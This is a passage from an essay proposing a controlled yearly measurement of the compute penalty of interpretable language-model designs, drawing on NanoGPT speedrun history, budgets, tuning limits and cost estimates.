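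Contests usually rank entries by time, which would favour designs that suit current chips. This has made little difference on the ordinary track so far. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that nearly all of the speedrun's gain came from using fewer operations, and only a factor of about 1.1 from running them faster. But the starting code was already well optimised, and new software for an interpretable design could speed it up by much more. An interpretable track should therefore record both time and operations.

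The first years of such a series can be misleading, as the speedrun's history shows. Its 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. But METR found that all but one of the first 20 records mainly imported or adapted known techniques, and over the whole contest, imported ideas account for a factor of 6.7 and newly invented ones for only 1.6. The estimate of 1.6-fold a year spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2's release in 2019, during which researchers developed many of those techniques. A new interpretable track would probably start with similar catching up. Its penalty might fall steeply for a year or two as contestants applied known techniques, and anyone extrapolating from that period would expect the penalty to vanish.

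Progress is also uneven. The record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by 20 per cent in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. If the interpretable design had not improved, its measured penalty would have risen by a quarter between June and October.

Contestants also find tricks that work only at one size. The speedrun's founder has said that some of its innovations probably won't scale. Muon did, and developers used it to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. When the organisers applied the speedrun's improvements to a model twelve times larger, the gains were only slightly smaller. A further weakness of an interpretable track is that contestants would try to pass the interpretability test with as little training compute as possible, so the organisers would need to hide parts of the test.

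### A yearly measurement

A more controlled version would measure the penalty once a year at a few compute budgets:

- All models train on the same public text with the same tokeniser, and neither changes from year to year. Designs that need concept labels use one published set, and the compute for making it counts towards their total.
- Each design gets five model sizes at each of three budgets, 10^19, 3 × 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP, with three random starting points for every size. The ordinary baseline also gets runs at 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP, because a design with a penalty of 100 would match only those.
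- The organisers update the ordinary baseline every year with the best current methods, and give every design the same compute for tuning.
- The interpretability test stays frozen, including its pass mark, hidden flaws and the AI that does the interpreting. Any new test runs alongside the old one for at least a year.
- A team that didn't develop the design repeats some of the runs from the published code.
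- The organisers publish the lowest loss at every budget, every failed run, and an uncertainty range for the penalty.

Madsen and colleagues already ran a scaling study that resembles the training part of this plan, but they did not tune each design separately or include a table of the losses.

Independent runs would catch ordinary mistakes as well as bias. In the speedrun, an AI agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug human contestants had missed for months. A mistake like that in either the baseline or the interpretable model would change the measured penalty.

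Tuning needs a limit because it can use any amount of compute. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that tuned the optimiser and related settings for one track of the contest. They used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips and 10,000 runs to reduce the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2 per cent. Such agents could make a comparison fairer if the organisers gave them the same number of hours on each design. That would at least remove the advantage developers have from knowing their own design best, although the agents may have been trained on far more text about ordinary transformers than about interpretable designs.

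### What it would cost

The main runs for an ordinary baseline and one interpretable design would take about 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Thirty short tuning runs for each design would bring the total to 4.8 × 10^21, about 6 per cent of the compute used to train Steerling-8B. The additional small baseline runs would add less than 1 per cent. On H100s running at 37 per cent of peak speed, the total would take about 3,600 chip-hours and cost about $12,500 at a 2024 rental price of $3.44 an hour. Small models often use chips less efficiently, so the cost might be twice that. Each further design would add roughly half the cost of the first two combined.

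People's time could easily cost more. If human testers spent half a day on each flaw, testing two designs with 200 planted flaws each would take 200 working days. It would be cheaper to use AI testers and have people check a sample of their results.

The measurements should be precise enough to detect large changes in the penalty. At a loss of 3 nats, with the exponent of 0.06 used earlier, a difference of 0.01 nats between repeated runs changes the penalty by about 6 per cent. If each year's penalty has a margin of error of 10 per cent, the change between two years has a margin of about 14 per cent. Growth of 1.5-fold a year would then be obvious after one year, while growth of 5 per cent a year would take about three years to detect.

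Extrapolating to the frontier is much harder. If the penalty grows as compute to the power of 0.05, it would rise by only 12 per cent between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP, which would be barely detectable with this measurement. But it would more than double between 10^20 FLOP and the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4. A power of 0.2 would be easy to detect at small scale, and would raise the penalty about 22-fold over that larger range.

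The baseline also seems to improve more slowly at small scale. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* interpolates a gain of 1.58-fold a year between 2012 and 2023 for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP, while Ho and colleagues' estimate, which covers much larger models, is nearly 3-fold. If interpretable designs can't adopt the methods that help mostly at large scale, the penalty could stay stable in the yearly measurement while growing at the frontier.

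Small models also can't do most of the long, multi-step tasks on which people would want to audit a frontier system. A well-proportioned ordinary model trained with 10^20 FLOP has only about 900 million parameters. The flaws in the test would therefore have to be simple, and reinforcement learning would be largely infeasible. Occasionally training a larger pair, one ordinary model and one interpretable, would help with some of this. At 10^22 FLOP each, the two runs would cost about $52,000 at the same prices and extend the range a hundredfold. Each would still use 50,000 times less compute than the estimate for Grok 4.
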